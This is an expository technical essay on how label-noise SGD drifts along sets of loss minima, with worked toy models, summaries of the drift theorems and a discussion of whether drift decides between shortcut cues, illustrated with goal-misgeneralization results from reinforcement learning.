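# Drift along one set of minima and the choice between separate families of solutions

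## What is the question, and what is needed to follow it?

A large neural network can usually fit its training data in many different ways. Some of these ways differ only in the numbers inside the network, and its answers stay the same. Others differ in which property of the input the network responds to, so two networks with identical training results can give opposite answers on new data.

Several theorems in deep learning theory describe what happens to a network after it has fitted its data. Roughly, the randomness in training keeps disturbing the network, which over a long time drifts along the set of equally good solutions towards flatter ones. The question here is whether these theorems also explain which solution a network ends up with when the solutions follow different rules. The answer depends on the geometry of the solutions, which is easy to get wrong.

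### Two cues for one label

Suppose every training image shows a coloured shape, and colour 1 always comes with shape 1 and label 1, colour 2 with shape 2 and label 2, and so on. *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (Scimeca, Oh and colleagues, 2021) uses data sets of this kind. It calls them diagonal because, in a table with colours as rows and shapes as columns, the training images fill only the diagonal. Colour and shape are both cues, meaning properties of the input that predict the label on the training data. A network that classifies by colour and one that classifies by shape both get a perfect training score, so distinguishing them requires an image from off the diagonal, such as colour 1 with shape 2.

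Scimeca and colleagues trained three kinds of network on simple synthetic images in which colour, shape, scale and orientation were all valid cues. All three learned to classify by colour, although nothing in the labels favoured it. They scored near 100% when graded by colour on every combination of the cues, and two of the three scored no better than chance when graded by anything else. This is a failure only if the designers intended another cue, such as shape, in which case colour is a proxy, but the training data would be the same whichever cue they intended.

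A model with two parameters, a and b, has the same ambiguity. It takes colour c and shape s, each coded as +1 or −1, and outputs a·c + b·s. In every training example, c = s and the label equals both, so any pair (a, b) with a + b = 1 fits perfectly. When c = 1 and s = −1, the output is a − b, which is +1 for (1, 0), −1 for (0, 1) and 0 for (½, ½).

A solution family is the set of parameter settings that fit the training data by relying on the same cue. Scimeca and colleagues prove that the colour family and the shape family both lie inside the set of perfect solutions and are disjoint, meaning they have no member in common, since no network can answer "colour 1" and "shape 2" at once. Disjoint families can still be connected, and much of what follows depends on this distinction. In the two-parameter model, one can move from (1, 0) to (0, 1) along the line a + b = 1, where every point fits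 the training data perfectly.

### Why it matters for safety

In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error from a reward, the same ambiguity can apply to the goal the agent pursues. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on CoinRun, a platform game, with the coin always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agents still dodged the obstacles and ran to the right-hand end, generally ignoring the coin. They also trained agents in a maze where the reward was always a yellow line. When these agents later had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, they took the gem 89% of the time. This is called goal misgeneralization, which means that an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but doesn't pursue the intended goal.

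An agent that stays competent in a new setting but pursues the wrong goal can do worse than one that stops working, which is often merely useless. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert partner. When paired with a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed that one too and accumulated negative reward, though it would have lost little or no reward by doing nothing. The paper's general explanation is that two parameter settings can both do well in training but differ at test time. Which one training produces depends on the model's inductive biases (its built-in leanings towards some solutions) and on random effects such as the initial parameters.

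Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained 100 agents on a simplified version of the yellow-line maze and changed only the random seed, which sets the initial parameters and the training mazes. Given a choice between a green line and a yellow gem, many agents preferred the line and others preferred the gem, and they mostly kept their maze-running skills. The split probably arose because the agents used cues slightly different from those a person would list. Screens make yellow by combining red and green, and some agents seem to have learned to find the yellow line through the red channel and others through the green.

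There is also no fixed ranking of cues to rely on. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) tested 108 agents on 276 pairs of objects in their own mazes, where shape tended to matter more than colour.

Better data can break a tie between solutions that perform equally well on the training set, but only if someone notices the tie. In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved how the agents generalized. *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) argues that ordinary testing gives too little assurance about widely deployed general systems, because networks that perform equally on the training set can compute their answers in different ways and so generalize differently. If so, it is useful to know how training behaves when solutions are tied and nobody intervenes.

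### What training does

A network's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. Write θ for all D of them together, so that one network is one point in a D-dimensional space. The loss measures how far the outputs are from the labels, averaged over n training examples:

L(θ) = (1/n) Σᵢ ℓᵢ(θ).

The gradient ∇L(θ) points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Gradient descent takes repeated steps in the opposite direction, θ → θ − η∇L(θ), where η is the step size. Gradient flow is the idealized version with infinitely small steps and no noise.

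In practice, models are usually trained with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which computes the gradient at each step on a minibatch of B random examples rather than the whole training set. The difference between the minibatch gradient and the full gradient is called gradient noise. Physicists often treat the strength of this noise as an effective temperature. To a first approximation, this temperature is proportional to η/B, so larger steps and smaller batches raise it. The analogy is loose because gradient noise varies across parameter space and is stronger in some directions than in others.

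With squared-error loss, a network that fits every example exactly has zero gradient on every example, so minibatch sampling adds no noise. To study noise at a perfect fit, theorists therefore often add fresh random errors to the training labels at every step. This label noise keeps the gradient noisy even when the network fits the true labels.

A network with more parameters than training examples can have a whole set of perfect fits, because each example imposes only one equation on the parameters. The equation requires the network's output on that input to equal its label. With D parameters, one equation typically leaves a surface of dimension D − 1, a second leaves D − 2, and n of them leave D − n. In *The loss landscape of overparameterized neural networks*, Cooper (2018) proved a version of this for networks with smooth activation functions and more parameters than data points. The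 set of perfect fits, if not empty, is a smooth surface of dimension D − n, possibly after an arbitrarily small change to the data. For a network with a million parameters and ten thousand single-number labels, that dimension is 990,000. The theorem gives the dimension of the set of minima but not how many separate pieces it has.

The Hessian, the D × D matrix of second derivatives of the loss, describes the loss around such a point. Its eigenvalues are the curvatures in D perpendicular directions. Cooper shows that at a typical perfect fit, n of them are positive and the other D − n are zero, so the loss rises across the set of minima and stays level along it. The trace of the Hessian is the sum of these curvatures and is the usual measure of sharpness.

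### A map with two valleys

A network with two parameters, u and v, can illustrate all the remaining terms. Its output is u·v·x, and it has a single training example, x = 1 with label 1, so the loss is L = ½(uv − 1)². If we plot the loss as height above the (u, v) plane, we see two long curved valleys, one where u and v are both positive and one where both are negative. The valley floors are the two branches of the curve uv = 1, where the loss is zero. The lowest route between the valleys goes over a pass at the origin.

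Each valley floor is a connected component of the set of minima, so you can move between any two points on it without the loss rising. The basin of a floor is the set of starting points from which gradient flow ends on that floor. In this map, the line u + v = 0 divides the two basins.

The barrier between two components is the smallest rise in loss needed to get from one to the other. Here it is ½, because every path between the two valleys must cross a line where u or v is zero, and the loss there is ½. This is easily confused with the linear barrier, which is the rise in loss along the straight line between two networks. The points (4, ¼) and (¼, 4) lie on the same valley floor with no barrier between them, but the loss on the straight line joining them rises to about 6.2, some twelve times the barrier between the two valleys.

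Sharpness varies along the valley floor. The trace of the Hessian there is u² + v², which is 2 at (1, 1) and about 16 at (4, ¼), so the valley is wide in the middle and narrows towards its ends.

Now add label noise. Let r be the difference between the output and the noisy label at some step. A line of algebra shows that one training step turns u² − v² into exactly

(1 − η²r²)(u² − v²).

Without noise, r is zero on the floor and nothing moves. With noise, r is sometimes positive and sometimes negative, but r² is positive either way, so for small steps u² − v² keeps shrinking. On the positive floor, it is zero only at (1, 1), the flattest point. This slow, systematic motion along a set of minima, caused by noise with no preferred direction, is called drift. Each step removes a fraction of order η², so the drift takes on the order of 1/η² steps. In *What Happens after SGD Reaches Zero Loss?*,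 Li, Wang and Arora (2021) prove a general version, in which label noise lowers the trace of the Hessian along a smooth set of minima on the same time scale.

Drift is one form of implicit regularization. Regularization is anything that favours some solutions over others that fit the data about as well. It is explicit when it is an extra term in the loss, such as a penalty on large parameters, and implicit when it comes from the training procedure. Implicit regularization doesn't require noise. For example, gradient flow on the map above leaves u² − v² unchanged, so a run that starts close to the pass, on the positive side, reaches the minima very near (1, 1) before any drift has happened. The claim that SGD "implicitly regularizes towards flat minima" can therefore mean either where the run first reaches the minima or where it goes afterwards.

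Every point on both valley floors computes the same function, since uv = 1 throughout. Drift here moves the network to flatter minima without changing its outputs, and a jump to the other valley wouldn't change them either. Wang and Zhu (2026) point out in *An Eyring-Kramers Formula for Singular Wells* that, in general, separate components may represent the same model, so claiming that two components behave differently requires checking their predictions or internal representations.

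### Where in the valley, and which valley

The first question is where a network goes within a component after reaching it, and the second is which component it reaches.

The drift theorems are about the first of these. Li and colleagues say explicitly that they study a mechanism that works inside a single basin. They presume that small steps rule out jumps between basins, because the number of steps a jump takes should grow like exp(1/η). Ignoring constants, at a step size η of 0.01, drift takes ten thousand steps and a jump takes about 3 × 10^43.

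The other question, which most of the mathematics leaves open, is which of several separate families of solutions training reaches. In *Noise-Driven Exploration and Transient Freezing Select Flat Minima in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) observe that most analyses of implicit regularization cover the late stage of training, when the network is already in some valley. In their experiments, repeated runs from the same starting point ended in separate clusters of solutions, all with zero training error.

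Does drift affect whether a network relies on colour or on shape? That depends on how the two families of solutions lie relative to each other, and there are three cases.

- **Connected, with sharpness falling all the way.** Both families lie on one valley floor, and the floor widens steadily from one to the other. The wide end may belong to the intended cue or to the proxy.
- **Connected, with a rise in sharpness between.** Both families lie on one floor, but it narrows somewhere along the way. The loss stays at zero and the noise still pushes back.
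- **Disconnected.** The families lie on different floors, and every path from one to the other has to climb.

The narrow stretch in the middle case is an entropic barrier, which *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (Di Carlo, Goddard and Schwab, 2025) explains with a small model. In the model, y is the position along a level valley floor, x is the distance from its centre line, and the loss is ½g(y)x², so g(y) sets the steepness of the walls. Noise at temperature T makes x fluctuate with mean square T/g(y). When the network is slightly up a wall, the loss also slopes down along the valley towards gentler walls. Averaged over the fluctuations, the resulting push along y is proportional to −T·g′(y)/g(y), which vanishes at zero temperature. A network approaching a narrow stretch is therefore pushed back even though the floor is level, and a plot of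 the loss along the floor would not show this resistance.

The cases are harder to tell apart in a real network than to define. The test that takes the least compute is to measure the loss along the straight line between two trained networks, but a high loss there is compatible with all three cases, as the points (4, ¼) and (¼, 4) showed. High loss on the line is also common. Huang and Deng (2026), in *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, review work in which the straight line between two solutions crosses high loss while a curved path between them stays low, and *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* (2022) reports the same pattern for networks that rely on different cues.

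## What do the theorems about drift prove, and where do they stop?

Three papers from 2019 to 2021 established the main results about drift. All three describe the same mechanism, which can be derived with a short calculation.

### How jitter turns into motion

Let X be a point on the set of minima and H the Hessian of the loss at X. The loss has positive curvature in the steep directions and zero curvature along the set. Suppose the loss is half the mean squared error, each step uses one random example, and label noise adds either +δ or −δ to that example's label.

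Take one steep direction with curvature h, and let Δ be the network's displacement from X in that direction. Each step multiplies Δ by (1 − ηh), which pulls the network back, and adds a random kick. The kick is η times the label error times the slope of the network's output. At a perfect fit the mean square of that slope is h itself, so the kick has variance η²δ²h. After a while pull and kicks balance, and the variance s of the displacement stops changing:

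s = (1 − ηh)²s + η²δ²h, so s = ηδ²/(2 − ηh) ≈ ηδ²/2.

Under label noise, the network fluctuates equally in all steep directions, whatever their curvature, with a variance of order η. A steeper direction has stronger gradient noise but also a stronger pull back toward the minima, and the two effects cancel. The network takes on the order of 1/η steps to settle into this state.

The gradient at the displaced point, to second order, is

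∇L(X + Δ) ≈ HΔ + ½ Σᵢⱼ ΔᵢΔⱼ ∂ᵢ∂ⱼ∇L.

The term HΔ averages to zero, because the network strays equally in both directions. The second-order term doesn't, because Δᵢ² is positive whichever way the network has strayed. On average ΔᵢΔⱼ is ηδ²/2 when i and j are the same steep direction and zero otherwise. What remains is a sum of terms ∂ᵢ²∇L, and swapping the order of differentiation turns this sum into the gradient of the trace of H. (The flat directions add nothing to that gradient along the set.) The average gradient along the set is therefore (ηδ²/4)∇tr H, and a training step multiplies it by −η:

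average movement per step = −(η²δ²/4) ∇_Γ tr H,

where ∇_Γ is the gradient taken along the set of minima only. Across the set, the pull of the walls swamps this tiny push. Along the set nothing opposes it, so it accumulates, and after about 1/η² steps the network has travelled a distance that doesn't depend on η.

We can check the formula against the two-valley map, where tr H is u² + v². The formula predicts that u² − v² shrinks by a fraction η²δ² per step. The exact calculation gave a fraction η²r², which approximately matches the prediction on average, since r² averages approximately δ² on the valley floor.

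### The local result

In *Implicit regularization for deep neural networks driven by an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck like process* (2019), Blanc, Gupta and colleagues found this mechanism and proved that it operates near any perfect fit of a smooth network. (An Ornstein-Uhlenbeck process is the standard model of jitter with a restoring pull.) They measure sharpness by the squared length of the gradient of the network's output, averaged over the training examples. At a perfect fit, this average is proportional to the trace of the Hessian.

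Suppose this measure has a non-zero slope along the set at a perfect fit θ*, and a run starts within η^0.5 of θ*. After η^−1.6 steps, the run will be at least cη^0.4 away from θ*, for some constant c, and the sharpness will have fallen by about cη^0.4. If the slope is zero, the run stays within η^0.44 of θ* for all of those steps. Both statements hold with a probability that approaches 1 very fast as η shrinks.

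The exponents fit the calculation above, since η^−1.6 steps at a speed of η² per step cover a distance of η^0.4. For η = 0.0001, ignoring constants, that is a distance of 0.025 in about 2.5 million steps. Covering a distance of order one would take 100 million steps. As η goes to zero, so does the distance the theorem covers. Damian, Ma and Lee (2021) remark in *Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers* that a movement this small can't affect the model's predictions.

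Blanc and colleagues informally describe the theorem's attracting points as the local minima of sharpness along the set. The formal statement requires only that the slope of sharpness along the set be zero, so local maxima also qualify.

Their experiments go further than the proof. They trained two-layer networks to fit a curve through 12 points in the plane. Without label noise, five random starting points gave five different curves, none of them simple. With label noise, ten starting points led to simple curves, close to straight lines between neighbouring points. In one run with label noise, the error first fell close to zero, and then the curve shortened much more slowly, to a length of about 4.3. In a run without label noise, the length stopped at about 5.2. Drift can therefore change what a network computes between its training points, which it can't do in the two-valley map, where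 every minimum gives the same function.

### Joining local phases

To get beyond a single neighbourhood, Damian and colleagues repeat the local analysis many times. They compare the noisy run with plain gradient descent on a regularized loss L + λR, where

λ = ηδ²/B and R = −(1/2η) tr log(1 − ηH/2) = Σᵢ (hᵢ/4 + ηhᵢ²/16 + …).

Here B is the batch size and the hᵢ are the eigenvalues of H. For small η, R is a quarter of the trace, as in the calculation above. For larger η, R penalizes large curvatures disproportionately. As η approaches 2 divided by the largest curvature, that curvature comes to dominate R.

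The proof uses a reference point for each phase and shows that the run equals the gradient-descent path from that point, plus jitter with mean zero, plus an error of at most one eighth of the distance the phase may cover. The end of each phase supplies the next reference point. Unless the run has already come close to a stationary point, each phase lowers the regularized loss by at least a fixed amount. The loss can fall only by a limited total amount, so the number of such phases is limited.

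The theorem proves that the run at some time comes within γ of a point where the gradient of L/λ + R has norm at most ε. Without the division by λ, every minimum of L would qualify when λ is small. The theorem requires smoothness and a condition that ties a small gradient to a small loss near the minima. It doesn't require tiny steps, because a large batch can make λ small instead.

A stationary point of the regularized loss needn't be a global minimum, or even a local one. For small λ, the chain of phases can't cross a barrier of fixed height, because all its reference points have training loss that goes to zero as λ does, and neighbouring reference points lie close together.

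Damian and colleagues also trained an image classifier, ResNet18, on the CIFAR10 data set from deliberately poor starting points. They produced one by training the network first on random labels and then on the true ones, which gave it perfect training accuracy but only 48% test accuracy. Ordinary minibatch training would stay at such a point. When they flipped labels at random with probability 0.2, the network moved to flatter solutions and came within one percentage point of the test accuracy of ordinary training from a random start. But they tracked accuracy and sharpness, which don't show whether the network drifted within one connected set of minima or crossed to another.

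### The limit theorem

Li and colleagues reach a statement about the whole path in a different way. They rescale time so that one new unit contains 1/η² training steps. On this scale, the noise has a fixed strength, while the pull towards the minima is multiplied by 1/η, which grows without bound as η goes to zero. Katzenberger (1991) had already studied random processes under such a pull in *Solutions of a stochastic differential-equation forced onto a manifold*.

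Li and colleagues handle the growing pull by following Φ(x) instead of x, where Φ(x) is the point at which gradient flow from x comes to rest. In the two-valley map, Φ sends (0.01, 0) to a point very near (1, 1) and (−0.01, 0) to a point very near (−1, −1). Moving along gradient flow doesn't change where the flow will end, so Φ stays constant along it. The growing pull therefore drops out, leaving the effect of the noise on Φ.

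They make two assumptions.

- **Assumption 3.1.** The loss L has three continuous derivatives. Γ is a smooth surface of dimension D − M in the D-dimensional parameter space (twice continuously differentiable), every point of Γ is a local minimum of L, and the Hessian has rank M everywhere on Γ. In other words, the loss curves upwards in every direction that leaves the surface.
- **Assumption 3.2.** U is an open region around Γ, and gradient flow from any point of U converges to a point of Γ. So Φ(x) lies on Γ for every x in U.

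If the surface consists of all perfect fits, and the gradients of the n training outputs are linearly independent at every point on it, then M equals n.

Theorem 4.6 then runs as follows. Suppose both assumptions hold and every run starts at the same point x(0) in U. Let Y be a solution, for all time, of

dY = Σ∥^½ dW − ½ H† ∂²(∇L)[Σ∥] dt − ½ P { 2 ∂²(∇L)[H†Σ⊥∥] + ∂²(∇L)[S] } dt,

starting from Y(0) = Φ(x(0)), and suppose Y never leaves U. Then for every fixed T > 0, the parameters after T/η² steps (rounded down) converge in distribution to Y(T) as η → 0.

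All the quantities in the equation belong to the current point Y:

- W is Brownian motion, the continuous version of a random walk.
- H is the Hessian, and H† is its pseudo-inverse, which inverts H in the steep directions and is zero in the flat ones.
- P is the first derivative of Φ. On Γ it is the projection onto the directions along the surface.
- Σ is the covariance of the gradient noise. Σ∥ is its part along the surface, Σ⊥ its part across the surface, and Σ⊥∥ the correlation between the two.
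- ∂²(∇L)[A] is shorthand for the sum Σᵢⱼ Aᵢⱼ ∂ᵢ∂ⱼ∇L, the same second-order term as in the jitter calculation.
- S is the matrix that solves HS + SH = Σ⊥. It is the covariance of the jitter, divided by η.

The dW term is random motion along the surface, and the term after it bends that motion to keep Y on the surface. The terms in braces are the drift. The last of them, which contains S, generalizes the drift derived above to noise of any shape.

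(As printed, the theorem has Y(0) = x(0), which is the same thing if the run starts on Γ. The fuller version in the paper's appendix has Φ(x(0)).)

### What the drift minimizes depends on the noise

Corollary 5.2 covers label noise. If Σ = cH on Γ for some constant c > 0, the equation shrinks to

dY = −¼ P ∇tr[cH] dt.

With c = δ², this is the movement per step found earlier, expressed in the new time variable. The dW term vanishes because label noise perturbs the network only in steep directions, so the limit path is deterministic and sharpness decreases along it.

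Corollary 5.1 covers isotropic noise, which is equally strong in all directions, so Σ is the identity matrix. Then

dY = P dW − ½ H† ∂²(∇L)[P] dt − ¼ P ∇ln|H|₊ dt,

where |H|₊ is the product of the non-zero eigenvalues of H. The terms before the last one describe Brownian motion on the surface. The printed corollary has ½ in place of ¼, but the general equation gives ¼. The valley model with loss ½g(y)x² confirms it, since the jitter across the valley has variance η/(2g) there and the average push along the floor is −g′/(4g).

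Label noise and isotropic noise can favour different minima, because the drift depends on a different measure of flatness in each case. Suppose the steep curvatures are 1 and 1 at one point of Γ and 0.1 and 3 at another. The drift under label noise favours the first point, where the trace is smaller (2 against 3.1), while the drift under isotropic noise favours the second, where the product is smaller (0.3 against 1).

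For noise of a general shape, the drift may not minimize any single quantity. Damian and colleagues show that the quantity the drift reduces can change from point to point, and they construct an example in which minibatch training cycles forever.

Without label noise, a perfect fit under squared loss has no gradient noise, so every term in the equation is zero and Y stays at Φ(x(0)).

### Why the path can't change component

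Li and colleagues prove that Y stays on Γ at all times. Y also moves continuously, and a continuous path can't get from one connected component of Γ to another without leaving Γ, so Y always stays in the component that contains Φ(x(0)).

The theorem allows the minima to form a manifold "possibly with multiple connected components" and describes the motion on each component separately, so the result doesn't depend on assuming that there is only one.

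Which component a run ends up on depends entirely on Φ(x(0)), and the theorem takes Φ as given. The equation for Y involves Φ only through its first and second derivatives at points of Γ, which depend on the shape of the loss near those points. Which distant starting points flow to which component affects only the initial value. If the loss were changed far away so that all other components vanished, Y would obey the same equation.

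The time scaling also hides the choice between components, which is made entirely during the descent to Γ. The descent takes only about 1/η steps, far fewer than the drift. In the rescaled time its duration shrinks to zero in the limit, so the path jumps from x(0) to Φ(x(0)) at time zero. The proof subtracts this jump so that the rest of the path is continuous.

Noise doesn't affect the descent either, once η is small enough. A lemma in *Simplicity Bias via Global Convergence of Sharpness Minimization* (2024) shows that, for the networks studied there, label-noise training from a point with positive loss converges to plain gradient flow as the step size goes to zero, and the loss then falls exponentially. Li and colleagues' ICLR 2022 slides list the implicit regularization of SGD before it reaches the minima as a direction for future work.

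The theorem doesn't rule out a jump between components in a real run, where the step size is fixed. It fixes T and lets η shrink, and the probability of changing component within T/η² steps then goes to zero. A jump presumably takes exp(1/η) steps, which exceeds T/η² for any T once η is small enough. Li and colleagues take that estimate from *On Learning Rates and Schrödinger Operators* (2020), which analyses how fast a noisy run approaches its long-run distribution. For certain losses with several valleys, the rate depends exponentially on the step size and becomes very slow when steps are small, whereas for a loss with a single, strongly convex valley it doesn't depend on the step size. The theorem holds for all sufficiently small η but doesn't specify how small η has to be.

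Results for other training methods have the same structure. *Singular-limit analysis of gradient descent with noise injection* (2024) treats dropout, which randomly perturbs a network's units during training. The limit is again a flow that starts at Φ of the initial point and stays on Γ, but a different quantity replaces the trace. For Adam, the optimizer behind most large language models, *Adam Reduces a Unique Form of Sharpness* (2025) describes about 1/η steps towards the minima, then about 1/η² steps along them. In these analyses, changing the optimizer or the source of the noise changes which minima on Γ the drift favours, but the drift still stays on Γ.

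### What "global" means here

Damian and colleagues and Li and colleagues call their results global in contrast to the local result of Blanc and colleagues, where the distance covered shrinks to zero with η. The global results cover runs long enough to travel a distance that stays the same however small η is. They don't compare one component with another, so they don't show that noise finds the flattest solution in the whole landscape. If the flattest point has a trace of 2 on one component and 20 on another, a run that lands on the second never gets below 20 in the limit.

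It may not even get to 20. Under label noise the limit path has no random part, so it goes downhill in sharpness and stops at the first place where no direction along the set leads further down. Take the valley model again, with two parameters x and y, output √g(y)·x and label 0, so that the loss is ½g(y)x² and the floor is the line x = 0. Let

g(y) = 2 + (y² − 1)² + y/2.

The sharpness on the floor is g(y). It has a minimum of about 1.5 near y = −1.06, another of about 2.5 near y = 0.93, and a hump of about 3 between them, near y = 0.13. A run that lands at y = 0.5 drifts to 0.93 and stays there, although the point near −1.06 is flatter and no barrier in the loss separates the two.

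When a rise in sharpness separates two connected families, the theorem for label noise shows that the network doesn't cross between them in the limit. Under isotropic noise it can cross, because the random motion along the set of minima and the push it has to overcome both keep a fixed strength in the rescaled time. A crossing then takes some multiple of 1/η² steps, with no exponential factor in 1/η. Whether an entropic barrier holds a network back for long therefore depends on how much of the noise points along the set of minima.

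Showing that the path reaches the lowest sharpness in its component requires an argument specific to the model. Li and colleagues give one for sparse regression, where the components are mirror images of each other and represent the same functions.

### Sets of minima that cross themselves

Assumption 3.1 requires the minima to form a smooth surface with the same number of steep directions everywhere. The assumption can fail in very small networks. If the label in the two-valley map is 0 instead of 1, the loss is ½u²v², and the minima are the two coordinate axes. They cross at the origin, where the Hessian is zero.

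*Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (Larsson, 2026) drops the assumption of a smooth surface. The noise is isotropic, and the loss may be any non-negative analytic function, one that equals its Taylor series near every point. Around each minimum, Larsson considers the volume of parameters with loss at most ε, which falls roughly like ε^λ as ε shrinks. Here λ is the learning coefficient at that minimum, not the λ of Damian and colleagues. Points with a smaller λ have more near-optimal parameters around them.

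The loss x₁⁴x₂², whose minima are again the two axes, shows what can happen at a crossing. The loss grows like a square around the x₁-axis, which gives λ = ½, and like a fourth power around the x₂-axis, which gives λ = ¼. For a run on the x₁-axis at distance x₁ from the crossing, a heuristic calculation gives an average push of 2/x₁ towards the crossing, which grows without bound as the run gets closer. The run reaches the crossing, switches to the x₂-axis and never returns. For the loss ½u²v², neither axis is favoured, and the run stops at the origin.

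If two families of solutions lie on branches that cross, drift can carry a network from one to the other, but not back. The direction depends on how much near-optimal volume surrounds each branch, which has no built-in connection to which cue the designers intended.

Larsson derives a candidate for the limiting motion on each part of the set, but leaves open whether noisy training converges to it and how to join the motions on different parts into one process. The method also doesn't directly extend to label noise, whose covariance equals the Hessian. Even with the weaker assumptions, the candidate path stays within the set of minima. It ends in the part with the most near-optimal volume among those it can reach "by continuous motion" through the set, so it can't reach a family on a disconnected component, however much volume surrounds that family.

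## When does drift decide between two cues?

Drift is most likely to replace one cue with another when a connected set of minima joins the two families of solutions and sharpness falls all the way from the first to the second. A two-parameter model has this geometry and can be solved exactly.

### An ellipse of minima

Suppose each input carries two cues, x₁ and x₂, and the network's output is

f = a·u²·x₁ + b·v²·x₂.

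The parameters are u and v. The constants a = 2 and b = 1 are the strengths of the two cues in the input. The only training example has x₁ = x₂ = 1 and label 1, so the loss is ½(2u² + v² − 1)².

The minima form the ellipse 2u² + v² = 1. Let s = 2u² be the share of the output that comes from cue 1, so that cue 2 contributes 1 − s = v². The network uses only cue 1, the strong cue, at s = 1 and only cue 2, the weak cue, at s = 0. The ellipse connects these two solutions at zero loss. When the cues disagree, with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −1, the output is 2s − 1, so its sign matches cue 1 if s is above ½ and cue 2 if s is below ½.

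At a perfect fit, the trace of the Hessian is the squared length of the output's gradient. The slopes of the output are 4u and 2v, so the sharpness is

16u² + 4v² = 4(2s + (1 − s)) = 4(1 + s).

For general strengths a and b, the sharpness is 4(a·s + b·(1 − s)). Here it falls steadily from 8 at the strong cue to 4 at the weak one, because the larger strength amplifies any change in u more.

### The first choice and its reversal

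Let r be the output minus the noisy label at some step. One training step multiplies u by 1 − 4ηr and v by 1 − 2ηr, so it multiplies the ratio u/v² by exactly

1 − 4η²r²/(1 − 2ηr)².

Under gradient flow the η² term vanishes, and u/v² stays constant. A run that starts at u = v = 0.01 keeps its initial ratio of 100. On the ellipse, u = 100v² gives u ≈ 0.705 and s ≈ 0.993, so the network relies almost entirely on the strong cue. This happens because u grows at twice the relative speed of v while both are small, and it has nearly fitted the label before v has grown much. At η = 0.01 this takes fewer than 200 steps.

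The outcome also depends on the size of the initial parameters. Starting from u = v = 10, both parameters have to shrink, but u shrinks faster, and gradient flow ends at s ≈ 0.02. *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models* (Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues, 2020) analyses this dependence for a family of simple linear networks.

Now keep training with label noise of ±δ. On the ellipse r² averages about δ², so the ratio u/v² shrinks by a fraction 4η²δ² per step. The general drift formula gives the same motion in terms of s, with one unit of time t equal to 1/η² steps:

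ds/dt = −8δ²·s(1 − s)/(1 + s).

In the solution, s/(1 − s)², which equals 2(u/v²)², shrinks like exp(−8δ²t). It starts at 20,000 and reaches 2, where s is one half, at t = ln(10⁴)/(8δ²). With δ = 0.5 and η = 0.01, this takes about 46,000 steps. s is still 0.98 after 10,000 steps and 0.9 after about 27,000, then falls faster, to 0.1 after about 60,000. The network fits the clean label closely throughout, but by the end it gives the opposite answer whenever the cues disagree.

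These figures use the small-step formula. *The Map Behind the Flow* (2026) derives a finite-step version for a two-factor model, in which label noise acts faster by a factor of 1/(1 − a), where a is the step size. The corresponding factor on the ellipse is 2/(2 − ηh), where h is the sharpness. At η = 0.01, this correction reduces the number of steps from 46,000 by about 4%.

### The direction depends on the parameterization

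Drift on the ellipse corrects the network if the strong cue is a proxy, but makes it worse if the strong cue is the intended one and the network had already learned the right thing. The calculation depends on the cues' strengths and how the parameters enter the output, not on which cue is intended.

Changing how the parameters enter the output changes the result, even with the same cues, strengths and training example:

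| Output on the training example | Sharpness on the set of minima | Where label-noise drift leads |
|---|---|---|
| 2u² + v² | 4(1 + s) | weak cue, s = 0 |
| 2u + v | 5 everywhere | nowhere |
| 2u + v² | 8 − 4s | strong cue, s = 1 |
| 2u⁴ + v⁴ | 16(√2·s^1.5 + (1 − s)^1.5) | a mixture, s = ⅓ |

The second row is a model with one trainable layer. Blanc and colleagues likewise found, in theory and in experiments, that label noise has no such regularizing effect on ReLU networks with only one trainable layer. In the third row, the strong cue has a single weight while the weak cue's weight is squared, and drift then reinforces the first choice.

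The choice between cues can depend as much on the optimizer as on the network. *Adam Reduces a Unique Form of Sharpness* proves that under label noise Adam's limiting path can stop only where the sum of the square roots of the Hessian's diagonal entries is stationary along the set of minima. On our ellipse, with u and v positive, this sum is 4u + 2v. It rises from 2 at the weak cue to a peak of about 3.5 at s = ⅔, then falls to 2.8 at the strong cue. A run that switched to Adam at s = 0.993 would start on the strong cue's side of the peak, so it should stay with that cue. For SGD, the corresponding measure of sharpness has no such peak and changes steadily from one cue to the other. In the paper's own experiment on a tilted ellipse with label noise of ±0.5, SGD moved to the flattest points and Adam settled elsewhere, closer to an axis.

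Even SGD with label noise doesn't always drift towards flatter minima. In *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?*, Xu, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) solved a deep linear network with several outputs, approximating SGD as minimizing the loss plus a small penalty on the squared minibatch gradient. If the label noise is equally strong on all outputs, the minimum of this objective is the flattest perfect fit. Otherwise it is a sharper solution, and with enough imbalance it can be arbitrarily sharp.

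### Two results that resemble drift

Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), a training method designed to find flat minima, also helped networks learn the harder of two cues in some experiments with real images. SAM computes each gradient at a point slightly uphill from the current one. Springer, Nagarajan and Raghunathan (2024), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Enhances Feature Quality via Balanced Learning*, compared it with SGD on data sets with two correlated cues. They then trained a linear classifier on each network's last layer to recover one cue at a time. On photographs of faces, the error for the harder cue, gender, fell from 20.9% with SGD to 15.1% with SAM, and the error for the easier cue, hair colour, fell from 10.9% to 8.7%.

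The proposed mechanism differs from the ellipse's, though the result looks similar. SAM weights training examples more evenly and slows the learning of cues the network has already learned well. Both effects operate while the network is still fitting its data. The measurement also shows how well a network represents a cue, which isn't the same as how much the network relies on it.

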